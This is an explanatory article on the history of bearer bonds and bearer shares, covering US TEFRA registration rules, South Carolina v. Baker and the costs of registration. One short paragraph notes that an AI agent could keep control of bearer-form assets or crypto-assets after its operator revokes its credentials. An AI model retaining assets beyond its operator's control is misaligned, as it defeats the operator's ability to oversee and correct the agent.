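# The abolition of bearer bonds and bearer shares, and what it implies for assets held by AI agents

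## What is a bearer security, and why can its holder not be identified?

A bearer security is a bond or share that belongs to whoever possesses the certificate. The issuer keeps no register of owners, and a holder proves ownership by producing the paper. Banknotes work in much the same way, but a bearer bond also entitles its holder to interest, and a bearer share to dividends and votes. Until the early 1980s, American states and cities sold almost all their bonds in bearer form. The United States then used tax penalties, beginning with a 1982 law, to end bearer bonds. Most bearer shares disappeared later, through the work of national legislatures and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

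### Coupons, registers and book entry

A bond divides a loan into pieces that investors can trade. The issuer owes interest on fixed dates and, at maturity, the principal, which is the sum it borrowed. Roberts (1987) described paper bonds in detail in *Report of Special Master*, which he wrote after the US Supreme Court appointed him to establish the facts in South Carolina's challenge to the 1982 law. Legally, the holder of a bearer bond was presumed to be its owner, and a seller completed a sale by handing over the certificate, without anyone having to tell the issuer.

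Holders collected interest using coupons attached to the bond. Usually twice a year, the holder cut off the coupon that was due and took it to a bank. That bank forwarded it to the paying agent, the bank that pays interest and principal to holders on the issuer's behalf. The paying agent inspected the coupon and paid the first bank with money the issuer had supplied in advance. The first bank then paid the holder, often charging a fee of $3 to $7 a coupon. At maturity, the holder presented the certificate itself in the same way to collect the principal.

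The holder stayed unknown because no step in this process recorded who owned a bond. The issuer knew which bonds it had sold and which coupons had come back. The bank that presented a coupon might know its customer, but a holder could detach a coupon and sell it separately, so the person who collected the interest might never have owned the bond.

When a bond is in registered form, someone keeps a list of its holders. Under the Treasury rules that Roberts quoted, a bond counts as registered if its ownership passes in one of two ways. The holder can surrender the certificate, and the issuer then reissues it or issues a new one to the new holder. Or the issuer, its transfer agent (the firm that keeps the register) or a depository can record the change in its books. This second method is called book entry, and it replaces circulating certificates with a record of ownership in an account, usually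 on a computer ledger. In pure book entry, a single "global" certificate may stand for the whole issue, and investors cannot obtain their own. With either method, the paying agent has a list of names, so it sends out interest by cheque or electronic transfer and holders don't have to clip coupons to collect it.

Even when a security is registered, the register may not name its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. Brokers often hold bonds as nominees, listed as owners on behalf of someone else, and one nominee may act for another in a chain. Roberts also noted that the seller of a registered certificate could endorse it and give it to the buyer without contacting the transfer agent. The buyer then had the benefit of the bond while the register still showed the seller.

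Owners and issuers can take bearer paper out of circulation by conversion or by immobilisation. Conversion replaces a bearer security with a registered one. Immobilisation keeps the security in bearer form but locks the certificate away with a depository or custodian, so that ownership changes only in that institution's records. The Depository Trust Company in New York, the largest American depository, held more than $99 billion of bearer municipal bonds in September 1985, alongside $144 billion of registered ones. Its staff cut the coupons and presented them for payment. When a customer sold, the certificate stayed in the vault while the depository debited one broker's account and credited another's.

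### Bearer shares

A share gives its owner votes and dividends, and the holder of a bearer share claims both by showing the certificate. According to the OECD's *Report on the Misuse of Corporate Vehicles for Illicit Purposes* (2001), companies usually had no duty to keep a share register for such shares. The certificate might have a serial number but bore no name. The owner of a registered share, by contrast, transfers it by a written instrument, and the company enters the new holder in its register.

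The word "bearer" meant different things in different countries. The OECD reported that holders in France, the Netherlands and Spain had to register with the company or the authorities before they could vote or collect dividends. France had abolished paper certificates in 1981, and its "bearer" shares were entries in the books of financial intermediaries, the regulated businesses through which people hold assets.

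Where bearer paper circulated freely, shares could conceal more than bonds. A bond entitles its holder to a sum of money, whereas someone who holds all the shares of a private company owns the company and, through it, any bank account, building or ship it has. When the share certificates change hands, so does control of these assets, but land registries and bank files still show the same company as owner.

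### Tracing, freezing and the good-faith buyer

Bearer paper has three separate properties that people often conflate when they call it "untraceable". The first is whether anyone can trace it, meaning find out who holds it or where it has moved. The second is whether anyone can freeze it, meaning prevent its transfer or payout without the holder's consent. The third concerns title, meaning whether an honest buyer takes it free of earlier claims, including the claim of a theft victim.

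As a rule a thief cannot pass on ownership, and the honest buyer of a stolen watch has to give it back. Courts made an exception for paper that passes by delivery, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Murray v. Lardner* (1864). On the night of 23 February 1859 a burglar broke open Lardner's safe in Philadelphia and took three $1,000 railroad bonds. The next day a stranger calling himself Dr A. D. Bates of Milford, Sussex County, New Jersey, used them to secure a $2,000 loan from Murray, a New York broker. Lardner discovered the theft two days after the loan. Nobody ever found Bates, and nobody could find a Milford in Sussex County on a map. The Court held that a defect in the seller's title does not affect a buyer in good faith, and that whoever challenges the holder must prove bad faith. It also approved an English ruling that even gross negligence does not amount to bad faith. The reason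 was commercial, since one of the English judges whom the Court quoted had warned that a duty to investigate every bill would paralyse the circulation of paper.

This protection ended once payment was overdue. Thieves took eight railroad bonds from the Virginia state capitol when Richmond fell in April 1865, and someone later sold them to an honest buyer. In a suit against the Norfolk & Petersburg Railroad, the court gave that buyer the bonds and the coupons not yet due at the sale, but held that the buyer had no title to the coupons already overdue.

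An issuer could freeze a bearer bond by refusing payment on its serial number, because the bond has to come back to the paying agent before anyone gets money for it. The US Treasury chose not to do this, and in 1867 its Secretary announced that the government "cannot protect and will not undertake to protect" people who lost such paper, and would pay whoever presented it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests for suspension of transactions in bearer securities* (2006), officials still would not suspend payment because of a claim or lawsuit until the security was overdue. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Information Concerning the Loss, Theft, or Destruction* (2018) treated a security as overdue six months after maturity. From then on, a claimant who established an interest could have the Treasury suspend redemption while both sides argued over ownership. The regulations also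 provided that if a disputed bond came in, the Treasury would try to tell the claimant what it knew about where the bond had come from.

Courts had already faced a similar question about banknotes. In *Miller v. Race*, an eighteenth-century English case on which the Supreme Court relied, a robber had taken a banknote from the mail and the bank had stopped payment. An honest holder sued the bank's cashier and won, because the rule on good-faith buyers gave the holder good title despite the stop order.

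A bank balance is almost the opposite of a bearer security. It is a debt the bank owes its customer, and it moves only when the bank changes its books. The bank knows who the customer is and can obey a court order to block the account. A payment reduces one account and increases another, so the payee does not buy a balance as one buys a bond. Even so, a payee who gave value in good faith can usually keep the money.

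Registered shares also give honest buyers some protection. According to an official comment on the Uniform Commercial Code, the model commercial statute that American states have adopted, the buyer of a bearer certificate needs only delivery, while the buyer of a registered certificate also needs either a valid endorsement or registration by the issuer (the comment is reprinted in the D.C. Code). A forged signature therefore defeats the buyer's claim. But if the issuer registers the transfer despite the forgery, the buyer can keep the new certificate, and the true owner can generally recover from the issuer. Companies can also restrict a registered shareholder's rights. Under British law at the time of the 2001 OECD report, a company could ask a nominee to name the beneficial owner. If the nominee refused, the company could suspend the votes, withhold the dividends and decline to register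 any transfer.

| | Bearer bond | Banknote | Bank balance | Registered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose cooperation does a transfer need? | Only the buyer's and seller's | Only the payer's and payee's | The bank's | The company's or transfer agent's, to change the register |
| Whose cooperation does a payout need? | The paying agent's | Nobody's; the holder simply spends it | The bank's | The company's |
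| Who can trace the holder? | Nobody, from records; the paying agent sees who presents the paper | Nobody, from records | The bank | The company, as far as the nominee |
| Who can freeze it? | The issuer at payout, where law and policy allow; police who find the paper | Police who find the note | The bank, usually under a legal order | The company or transfer agent, where law allows |
| Does a good-faith buyer take it free of earlier claims? | Yes, until it is overdue | Yes | A payee who gave value usually keeps the money | Only with a valid endorsement or after registration |

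A bearer bond is like a banknote in how it changes hands and how hard it is to trace, but it differs in how the holder gets paid. People can pass a banknote around for years without dealing with the issuer, while a bondholder has to go through the paying agent to earn anything from the bond. The holder of a bearer share in a private company also depends on the issuer, because the company has to recognise the holder's votes. However, whoever holds all the shares can usually choose the directors who decide whether to recognise those votes, which makes the share more like a banknote than it first appears.

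### Reasons for holding bearer paper

Much of the use of bearer paper was lawful. Before 1982, American states and cities could issue bonds in either bearer or registered form. Many let holders convert bearer bonds into registered ones, but Roberts found that only a tiny minority did, perhaps because they preferred the bearer form or perhaps just out of habit. The OECD's 2001 report listed easier transfer and savings on stamp duty, notaries' fees and the printing of new certificates as advantages of bearer shares. Some owners wanted privacy for reasons unrelated to crime.

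The same features served people who were evading tax, laundering money (disguising the origin of criminal proceeds) or concealing that they controlled a company. *The Puppet Masters* (2011), a World Bank study of how corrupt officials hide assets, quoted a company-formation firm's sales material on this point. Owners who did not have the certificates with them when questioned, the firm advised, could truthfully swear that they did not own the company. The study also described a British Virgin Islands company that bought a block of flats and an apartment hotel in Belgium with money from the Zambian government. A London judge found in 2007 that the purchase was a pay-off to an associate of the former president, Frederick Chiluba. When regulators had asked the solicitor who set up the company who owned it, he replied that he had no idea who was holding the bearer shares. (An appeal court later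 found that he had been negligent and not dishonest.)

Ships attracted particular attention after governments began to worry that terrorists might own them. The OECD's *Ownership and Control of Ships* (2003) examined how owners could stay hidden, and found that company law mattered more than shipping registers, because registers accept companies as owners and the people behind a company can conceal themselves. The report called bearer shares "perhaps the single most important (and perhaps the most widely used) mechanism" for complete anonymity. Antigua and Barbuda's incorporation form let an applicant enter a number of bearer shares in place of the shareholders' names and addresses. Anguilla's ship register advertised bearer shares as an attraction. Stricter registers offered only a partial defence. The governments that answered an OECD questionnaire said they stopped checking once they had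 established that a foreign parent company legally existed.

The evidence is weaker on how often this happened. The 2003 paper relied on registration rules, forms and advertising, and drew heavily on OECD work from 2001, but it did not count the ships whose owners used bearer shares. The World Bank study found bearer securities in roughly 1 percent of the corruption cases it counted. But many countries had restricted bearer shares by then, and a sample of known cases will tend to miss owners whom nobody managed to identify. Investigators from Latin America and the Caribbean told the World Bank that bearer-share companies were still obstructing their work.

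These distinctions now matter for AI agents, which are AI systems that act, including by making payments, with little or no human approval of each step. An operator can revoke an agent's credentials for the operator's bank account, and the bank will then refuse the agent's instructions. But the agent may keep control of assets it has already acquired if whoever possesses them controls them, as with bearer bonds and some crypto-assets.

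## How did the United States end bearer bonds without prohibiting them?

Congress ended bearer bonds by taking tax benefits away from people who issued or owned them, until a bond was far more expensive to sell in bearer form than in registered form. It never made issuing or owning one an offence. Nearly all the rules come from section 310 of the *Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act of 1982* (TEFRA).

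### From energy bonds to all long-term debt

American states and cities can borrow cheaply because investors owe no federal income tax on the interest. In 1980 Congress began requiring bonds to be registered to qualify for this exemption, first for certain energy bonds and later that year for bonds that subsidised housing and mortgages.

Roberts, who traced this history for the Supreme Court, found the reasons in an explanation by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. Some heirs had removed bearer bonds from a dead relative's possession and left them off the estate tax return, and officials struggled to prove that the deceased had owned them. Other people had bought bearer municipal bonds with undeclared income, especially income from crime. The interest was tax-free anyway, so these buyers gained a place to keep money that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could not connect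 to them. The staff added that Congress did not yet think it appropriate to cover every tax-exempt bond.

Two years later Congress needed revenue. *Bearer or Registered?* (2005), an article by a practising tax lawyer, traces the change to the tax cuts of 1981, which threatened to increase the federal deficit. Stricter enforcement would bring in money without higher tax rates, and no politician was likely to defend tax evaders. IRS studies estimated the "tax gap" from otherwise legal activities at $29.3 billion in 1973 and $87.2 billion in 1981. Roberts equated this gap with unreported income.

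Inflation explains part of that growth, since consumer prices roughly doubled over the same years. The totals also covered every kind of unreported income, and nobody had worked out how much of it involved bearer bonds. The National Governors' Association later objected that officials had offered anecdotes about bearer bonds but no measurements. Roberts replied only that he knew of no legal rule making a law's validity depend on the quality of the testimony supporting it.

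Congress had better evidence that reporting mattered. A Treasury study found that taxpayers paid tax on 99 percent of wages subject to withholding, and on 85 to 89 percent of the interest and dividends that payers reported to the IRS. For capital gains, which no third party reported or withheld tax on, the share was 68 percent, or 56 percent by another IRS estimate. Wage earners and investors differ in other ways, so reporting may not account for the whole difference. A bank cannot report interest under the owner's name if it does not know who the owner is, so any reporting system Congress built would miss the interest on bearer bonds.

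In February 1982 the Treasury asked Congress to require tax withholding on interest and dividends, wider reporting, and registration of all industrial development bonds. These are municipal bonds whose proceeds go to private businesses, and they made up more than half of the municipal market that year. The Treasury also wanted to restrict what these bonds could finance, and state and local officials concentrated on fighting that restriction. Five of the roughly fifteen people who testified opposed registration. Governor Carey of New York warned that it could raise the interest rate on each issue by a quarter to half a percentage point.

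Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the tax-writing committee of the House of Representatives, then proposed a much broader bill, H.R. 6300. It required registered form for almost all debt with a term of more than one year, whether the borrower was the federal government, a city or a company, and expressly let issuers use book entry. John Chapoton, the Treasury official in charge of tax policy, told the committee that criminals used bearer bonds as a medium of exchange, and that the Treasury's experience with registering federal debt and housing bonds had been good.

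H.R. 6300 never left the House committee, but in July the Senate Finance Committee put the House bill's registration rule into its own bill. The senators argued that the country could not have a fair and efficient reporting system while issuers kept selling large amounts of long-term bearer debt. They expected registration to make it harder to hide income and property from income, estate and gift taxes, and thought it might leave criminals with fewer substitutes for cash. Because they worried that registration would make bonds harder to trade, they allowed book entry and exempted some kinds of debt. The Senate set aside twenty hours to debate the bill, but no one mentioned registration during the debate. Both houses passed the final version on 19 August 1982, and it became law on 3 September.

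The rule was to apply to bonds issued after 31 December. By late October some state and local governments had told the Treasury and Congress that they could not be ready in time, and Congress gave municipal issuers until 30 June 1983.

### What it cost to issue or hold a bearer bond

According to *Bearer or Registered?*, Congress did not ban bearer bonds for two reasons. The congressional tax committees wanted to keep control of the legislation, which in practice meant writing it as tax law. The government and American companies also depended on foreign lenders, who expected bearer bonds.

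Congress directly required registration only for the federal government's own debt. The Treasury and federal agencies had to issue publicly offered debt with a maturity of more than one year in registered form, and for long-term Treasury bonds this requirement took effect as soon as the act became law. The Treasury had little left to change, since nearly half of its marketable debt was in book entry by 1970, according to FH Magazine, and it had issued its last bearer bill (a short-term security) in 1977.

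States and cities could still issue bearer bonds, but the interest on them would be taxable. Witnesses told Roberts that losing the exemption would raise a municipal issuer's interest costs by some 28 to 35 percent, because investors who owe tax on their interest demand a higher rate. Suppose a town borrows $10 million at 7 percent, paying $700,000 of interest a year. Without the exemption, it would pay a rate of about 9 to 9.5 percent, or between $196,000 and $245,000 more each year. By Carey's most pessimistic estimate, registration would cost $50,000 a year on the same loan, so even an official who believed the critics would have chosen to register. Roberts found that no state or local government had issued a bearer bond since the rule took effect. South Carolina challenged the law in the Supreme Court and lost.

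A company that sold bearer bonds to the American public could no longer deduct the interest from its taxable profit. It also owed an excise tax, on issuing the bonds, of 1 percent of the principal for each calendar year or part of a year until maturity. A bond issued in December 2004 and due in January 2006 would run for little more than a year, but the tax would be 3 percent because the term included parts of three calendar years.

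A company that sold $100 million of ten-year bearer bonds at 10 percent interest would owe $10 million in excise tax if it issued them at the start of January and they matured at the end of December in the tenth year. If it issued them in July, they would be outstanding in eleven calendar years and the tax would be $11 million. The company also could not deduct the $10 million of interest it paid each year. At 46 percent, the top federal corporate income tax rate in the early 1980s, the deduction would have saved it $4.6 million a year. Registered bonds at the same interest rate would therefore have cost the company $5.4 million a year after tax, while the bearer bonds would have cost the full $10 million a year, in addition to the excise tax.

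Interest payments normally reduce a company's "earnings and profits", the running total that determines whether a payout to shareholders counts as a taxable dividend. Congress also decided that, in most cases, interest a company could not deduct because of TEFRA could not reduce this total either.

An American who sold a bearer bond could not deduct a loss, and any gain was taxed as ordinary income rather than at the lower rate for capital gains. These penalties affected only people who declared the sale, which tax evaders were unlikely to do. Most of the pressure therefore had to fall on issuers, since evaders could not buy new bearer bonds if nobody issued them.

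Congress penalised either the issuer or the holder of a company's bearer bonds, but not both. The Internal Revenue Service's *Temporary Income Tax Regulations Under the Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act* (1982) included an example in which a corporation sells bonds to the public in July 1983 and issues three of them to one investor in bearer form. The corporation owes excise tax on those three and cannot deduct their interest. The investor can still deduct losses and claim capital gains treatment on them, and the registered bonds in the same issue are unaffected. Municipal issuers never owed the excise tax, so holders of their bearer bonds could not deduct losses or claim capital gains treatment.

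| Bearer bond with a maturity of more than one year | Consequences for the issuer | Consequences for an American holder |
|---|---|---|
| Company bond sold to the American public | Excise tax and no interest deduction | None |
| Company bond sold abroad under the original exception for foreign buyers | None | No deduction for losses; gains taxable as ordinary income |
| State or city bond sold to the American public | A higher interest rate, to compensate investors for the tax | Interest taxable; no deduction for losses; gains taxable as ordinary income |

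Americans could still hold bearer bonds without penalty in some circumstances. For example, brokers could hold them for sale to customers. Individuals could hold them through a bank or other financial institution that reported their interest and sale proceeds to the IRS, so these owners were no longer anonymous.

### What counted as registered

On 15 November 1982, ten weeks after TEFRA became law, the IRS published its first definition of registered form, which allowed transfer by reissue of the certificate or by book entry. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Obligations issued after December 31, 1982, required to be in registered form* requires a book entry to identify the owner of an interest in the bond. For bonds issued after 20 January 1987, the IRS added the condition that the issuer or its agent keep the register. The register must cover both the principal and the interest, so a bond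 with a registered principal and loose coupons would not qualify.

Any bond outside this definition counts as a bearer bond, including a registered bond whose owner has the right to exchange it for a bearer certificate at some point before maturity. Without this rule, an issuer could have sold registered bonds and let buyers convert them the next day. If someone exchanges a bearer bond with the issuer for one that can never return to bearer form, the new bond counts as registered from then on.

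Whether a bond counts as registered depends more on how its ownership can be transferred than on the wording of the certificate. In another of the Internal Revenue Service's 1982 examples, a town issues a single bearer certificate to a bank, and the bank sells interests in it to investors. The bond still counts as registered because the bank has agreed that every transfer will go through its books. The investors' names appear in the bank's records, and the town may never see them. Registration in this sense ensures that the issuer or an intermediary knows who the owner is and can report the income, but it does not create a public list of owners.

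TEFRA exempted several kinds of debt from registration. Companies could issue bearer debt that fell due within a year, individuals could issue any debt in bearer form, and neither companies nor municipalities had to register debt "not of a type offered to the public". To apply the last exemption, the IRS looked at whether similar debt was publicly offered or traded. A company's note to its bank under a credit agreement was exempt, as was a note that one company gave another in part payment for a business. But a town that sold bonds to three local banks still had to register them, even though the banks promised to hold them as investments, because similar municipal bonds traded on the market. A small private company that sold debentures (a type of bond) to only 30 people also had to register them.

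Private and short-term bonds were exempt from the penalties on company debt. In case borrowers switched to them, Congress allowed the Treasury to extend the penalties to any type that people often used to avoid tax. By 2005, according to *Bearer or Registered?*, the Treasury had never used this power.

### The exception for bonds sold abroad

The most important exemption covered bonds sold to foreigners. American borrowers relied on foreign money, much of which came from the Euromarkets, the offshore markets where issuers sell securities outside their home countries. Investors there mainly bought bearer securities, and many would have bought other bonds if an American issuer had asked for their names. The terms of a bearer bond therefore often required the issuer to repay it early if a change in the law forced holders to identify themselves, although the issuer could sometimes pay extra to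 cover a tax instead.

To use the exception, an issuer needed arrangements "reasonably designed" to ensure that only non-Americans bought the bonds when they were first sold. The rules count American citizens, residents of the United States and American companies as Americans. Interest had to be payable only outside the country, and the bond had to carry a printed warning that any American holder would face limitations under the income tax laws.

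The condition about interest was easier to meet than it sounds, because under the 1982 regulations it depended on where the holder presented the coupon. A holder who presented it to a paying agent abroad could have the money wired to an account in the United States. Presenting it in New York broke the condition even if the money went to a foreign account.

At first the IRS relied largely on securities law to judge whether an issuer's sales arrangements were good enough. An offering could qualify if the issuer did not have to register it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, because the offering was intended for foreigners. When the SEC proposed to change how it interpreted that law, the IRS wrote a separate test and published the final version in *Registration Requirements with Respect to Certain Debt Obligations* (1990). For bonds issued after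 7 September 1990, issuers have been able to choose between two sets of selling restrictions, which lawyers call TEFRA C and TEFRA D after the paragraphs of the regulations that contain them.

Under TEFRA C, the whole sale takes place outside the United States. The issuer and its underwriters (the banks that sell the new bonds) cannot have significant dealings between the United States and a foreign country in connection with the issue. They do not have to print a warning or collect certificates from buyers, but a single sales call to or from someone in the United States can trigger the excise tax. American issuers can use TEFRA C only in narrow cases, mainly through overseas branches of banks.

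Any issuer can use TEFRA D, but it involves more paperwork. During an initial restricted period, which the IRS's draft set at forty days, the issuer and its distributors may not offer or sell the bonds to Americans or to anyone in the United States, with some exceptions for financial institutions. They also may not deliver certificates in the United States for bonds sold in that period. Before paying any interest or delivering a certificate, the issuer must receive a statement that the owner is not an American or belongs to an exempt group.

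The draft had seven requirements. Issuers and their advisers complained that they could break the rules through no fault of their own, and that a few improper sales could disqualify an entire issue. The Internal Revenue Service cut the list to three, covering sales, delivery and certification. A distributor now complies if it promises not to sell to Americans and has reasonable procedures for making sure that its sales staff know the restrictions. If one of them still makes a mistake, the issuer does not owe the excise tax.

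The certificate under TEFRA D does not have to name the bond's owner. A clearing organisation such as Euroclear or Clearstream, which holds securities for banks and settles their trades, can provide it based on statements from its members. This let issuers exclude Americans while everyone else stayed anonymous. However, the certificate covered only who owned the bond on one date, and nobody had to certify later sales. An American who bought the bond abroad a year later faced only the penalties for holders, and could avoid those by not disclosing the bond.

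A foreign company with no other connection to the United States could also owe the excise tax if its underwriters had marketed bearer bonds to people there. Issuers around the world therefore wrote the TEFRA restrictions into their documents. Even the World Bank and similar bodies, which treaties exempt from American tax, routinely followed the restrictions.

In 1984 Congress gave American issuers a reason to prefer bearer bonds when they sold abroad. Until then the United States had imposed a 30 percent withholding tax on interest that American borrowers paid to foreigners, and companies avoided it by borrowing through subsidiaries in the Netherlands Antilles. Congress exempted most of this interest, which it called "portfolio interest," but not interest on bank loans or interest paid to related parties. Foreign holders of registered bonds had to identify themselves on a form to claim the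 exemption, while holders of bearer bonds sold under the TEFRA rules did not.

This arrangement was hard to reconcile with a policy of discouraging bearer debt, and it also had odd results. For example, bearer debt with a maturity of between 184 days and a year was exempt from TEFRA, but had to carry the printed warning about TEFRA penalties to qualify for the portfolio interest exemption.

The Hiring Incentives to Restore Employment (HIRE) Act of 2010 removed the tax advantage for bearer bonds sold to foreigners. For bonds issued after 18 March 2012, an American issuer cannot deduct the interest on a publicly offered long-term bearer bond, even if it sells the bond only to foreigners, and the holder can no longer claim the portfolio interest exemption. Until then, foreign investors could buy anonymous bearer bonds from American companies, almost thirty years after those companies had stopped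 selling them at home.

Some bearer debt remains possible. Congress kept the foreign exception for the excise tax, so foreign issuers can still sell bearer bonds outside the United States if they follow the TEFRA restrictions. The exemptions for debt of a year or less, for private loans and for individuals' notes were still in the regulations in December 2025.

The IRS also treats some bonds as registered for tax purposes even though investors could receive bearer certificates in limited circumstances. In 2006 it accepted paperless bonds whose holders could obtain bearer certificates if the clearing system collapsed. In 2012 it extended this treatment to immobilised bonds, where one global bearer certificate represents the whole issue. Investors in such an issue may receive their own bearer certificates only if the clearing system fails, the issuer defaults, or a change in tax law harms the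 issuer.

### Bonds already in circulation

TEFRA let anyone who had bought a bearer bond before the deadline keep clipping its coupons until maturity, without surrendering it. A thirty-year bond that a town issued in June 1983 could therefore have paid interest to an unknown holder until 2013. The IRS also let holders continue switching older bonds between registered and bearer form. If a company had issued registered bonds in 1980 with a right to convert them into bearer form, an investor who bought one in 1983 could still ask for a bearer certificate, and the bond kept its exemption from the new rules.

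This meant the government did not have to recall bonds whose owners it could not contact, but it made the process slow. The U.S. Treasury stopped issuing marketable securities on paper in 1986, and the last of these matured in May 2016. The Treasury's bearer bonds had all matured years earlier. Its *Bearer and Registered Securities Balances as of October 31, 2008* listed $36.8 million of paper securities that had not yet matured, all registered. The most recent bearer securities in the table had matured between one and five years earlier.

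Many holders never redeemed their certificates. In October 2008 the Treasury still owed $107.2 million on 67,186 matured bearer certificates, averaging about $1,600 each, and almost all had been due for more than five years. The amount had fallen to $93.7 million by the end of 2016, according to *Bearer and Registered Securities Balances as of December 31, 2016*. The newest available figure, in *Bearer and Registered Securities Balances as of November 30, 2020*, is $87.3 million, so holders had redeemed less than a fifth of the 2008 total in twelve years.

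The Treasury's records don't show whether these certificates were destroyed, forgotten or kept by people who would rather not present them. The lack of a register probably doesn't fully explain why they remain unredeemed. In November 2020, $36 million of matured registered certificates was also unredeemed, even though the Treasury had a name on file for each one.

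## What did registration cost, and what did it achieve?

The best evidence comes from South Carolina's lawsuit against the Treasury. Roberts gave both sides about a year to gather documents and depositions. In November 1985 and January 1986 he heard three weeks of testimony from state officials, bond dealers, tax investigators and statisticians. The National Governors' Association joined the case on the state's side. Municipal issuers had been registering bonds for only about two and a half years by then, so the evidence was better on the costs of the change than on its long-term effects.

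### The constitutional challenge

South Carolina argued first that Congress could not dictate the form in which a state borrows, because the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Its second argument relied on intergovernmental tax immunity, a doctrine that limits how far the federal government and the states may tax each other. In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895), the Supreme Court had held that the Constitution did not allow a federal tax on the interest from state bonds. If that was still the law, Congress could not threaten to impose one.

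In *South Carolina v. Baker* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments by seven votes to one. On the Tenth Amendment, the majority treated the law as an outright ban on bearer bonds, because the penalty left states no realistic choice, and held that even a ban would have been valid. Three years earlier, the Court had decided that states must protect themselves from federal regulation through the national political process, and that judges should not declare areas of state activity off limits to Congress. South Carolina complained that Congress had relied on anecdotes and chosen a remedy that would not work. The majority replied that courts had no authority to second-guess the factual basis of a law, and the state had not been shut out of the political process or singled out.

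The governors added that Congress had in effect forced state legislatures to rewrite their laws. Justice William Brennan, who wrote the majority opinion, replied that any federal rule about a state's own activities may require the state to change its laws. Otherwise, he argued, a state could escape a rule just by writing its existing practice into a statute.

The tax argument was harder to answer. The Treasury and Roberts had suggested that the Court could uphold the law without overruling *Pollock*, since states could avoid the tax by registering their bonds. Brennan rejected this because, he reasoned, Congress cannot make an unconstitutional tax constitutional by attaching a condition to it. He agreed with South Carolina that the law conflicted with *Pollock*, but concluded that *Pollock* was no longer good law.

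In 1895, judges regarded a tax on income from a government contract as a tax on the government, which might end up bearing part of the cost. From the late 1930s the Court abandoned this reasoning for public employees' salaries, leases and contractors. The immunity for bond interest survived only because a statutory exemption, in place since 1913, kept the question from coming up. Under the modern rule, Congress may tax people who hold state bonds as long as it does not discriminate against the states. The majority found no discrimination, since companies faced comparably severe penalties and the federal government had to register its own bonds.

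Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented. She thought the majority had ignored the practical consequences of its ruling, because taxing the interest on state bonds would raise the cost of borrowing by about a third. She accepted that taxing only bearer bonds was a milder step, but feared that Congress would gradually erode state independence. Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result but would have decided the Tenth Amendment question on the narrower ground that registration had barely affected the states.

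The ruling settled whether Congress could require registration, but not whether registration was worth its cost. South Carolina and the governors had disputed several of Roberts's findings about costs and interest rates, and the majority said it did not need to consider their objections. Roberts had heard experts from both sides as fact-finder, but the Court never reviewed those findings.

### The cost of changing over

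Before TEFRA passed, the Treasury had studied the cost of registration for only one hypothetical bond issue, of $80 million. It found that registered form would be cheaper, but most municipal issues were far smaller.

States first had to change their laws. New Jersey found 47 statutes that needed amending, while Kansas amended 86 provisions and repealed three. Michigan had required an original signature on every certificate. This became impractical once each sale meant issuing a new certificate, so the state authorised printed signatures. Michigan also received a freedom of information request for the names of all its registered bondholders, which raised a privacy problem that bearer bonds had never posed. New Jersey's treasurer reported that the transition took much of eleven temporary employees' time and hundreds of hours of overtime.

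Nobody added up these costs for the whole country. Roberts judged them "neither trivial nor extraordinary", and no witness could name a government that had been unable to borrow because of registration. State and local governments issued $83 billion of new bonds in 1983 and $102 billion in 1984. Their borrowing had been growing since the 1970s, so the increase shows only that registration did not stop the growth.

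The plaintiffs also argued that the loss of independence was a harm in itself. One of their lawyers told Roberts, "I don't know how to describe it, but it is a separate burden." Governor Thompson of Illinois testified that he had not known his state's bonds were in bearer form before TEFRA, which did not help this argument.

### The cost of running a registered issue

Both sides hired the same organisation, the Government Finance Research Center, to collect data on running costs from 39 issuers and 87 transfer agents. Herman Leonard, a Harvard professor working for the governors, and Donald Puglisi, a finance professor at the University of Delaware working for the Treasury, analysed the data together and wrote a joint report. Their agreement makes these the most reliable figures in the case, although the sample included only 39 of roughly 47,000 issuers.

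Leonard and Puglisi found no statistically significant difference between bearer and registered bonds in the cost of bringing an issue to market. Each registered certificate was cheaper to print, but issuers tended to print more. Costs differed after the bonds were issued. The issuer of a bearer bond paid its paying agent to process coupons and repay principal. The issuer of a registered bond generally paid a minimum annual fee, and sometimes a further charge based on the number of transfers and redemptions. The minimum fee was a heavier burden on small issues because they had less debt to spread it over.

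| Size of issue | Extra cost of registration per $1 million borrowed, over 20 years | Effect on the whole issue, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $575,000 | $6,500 | About $190 more |
| $1 million | $3,300 | $165 more |
| $25 million | −$300 | $375 less |
| $100 million | −$500 | $2,500 less |

Registered and bearer bonds cost about the same for issues of $15 million to $18 million. The study assumed that every bond ran for twenty years, but small issues usually matured sooner. The Treasury argued that the figures for issues of $1 million or less could therefore be too high, and Roberts accepted that they might be overstated by as much as half.

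In 1983, 76 percent of new municipal issues were smaller than $10 million, but issues of $10 million or more raised 83 percent of the money. Registration therefore made most issues slightly more expensive to run, but most of the money was in issues where it made little difference or saved money. If every 1983 issue below $10 million had cost the extra $3,300 per $1 million, the total would have been about $47 million over twenty years, or $2.3 million a year nationwide. This estimate is probably too high, because the extra cost per $1 million was lower for larger issues.

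Issuers also lost a little interest on float, the money they had deposited with the paying agent but bondholders had not yet collected. Holders of bearer bonds were slower to collect, so a $10 million bearer issue could earn between $1,200 and $3,500 more over twenty years than a registered one. However, about 80 percent of the issuers surveyed received none of this interest from either type of bond.

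Depositories that stored bonds saved more from registration. The Depository Trust Company spent about $148 a year on a $1 million bearer issue and $22 on the same issue in registered certificates. For a $20 million issue, the figures were more than $2,600 and about $307. Bearer bonds cost more because staff had to clip and present the coupons, and because the certificates needed more security and insurance. Pure book entry, where the depository held at most one certificate, cost $4.80 a year whether the issue was $1 million or $100 million.

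The savings went first to banks, brokers and investors. Owners of registered bonds no longer paid to cash coupons, received their interest sooner and could replace a lost certificate more easily. Issuers may have gained indirectly. Underwriters buy bonds from the issuer and resell them at a higher price, and the gap between the two prices narrowed after TEFRA. But competition and falling interest rates also narrowed it, and neither side worked out how much of the narrowing was due to registration. Small issuers could in principle have avoided their extra costs by using pure book entry, but only 56 issues of any size used it between December 1982 and October 1985.

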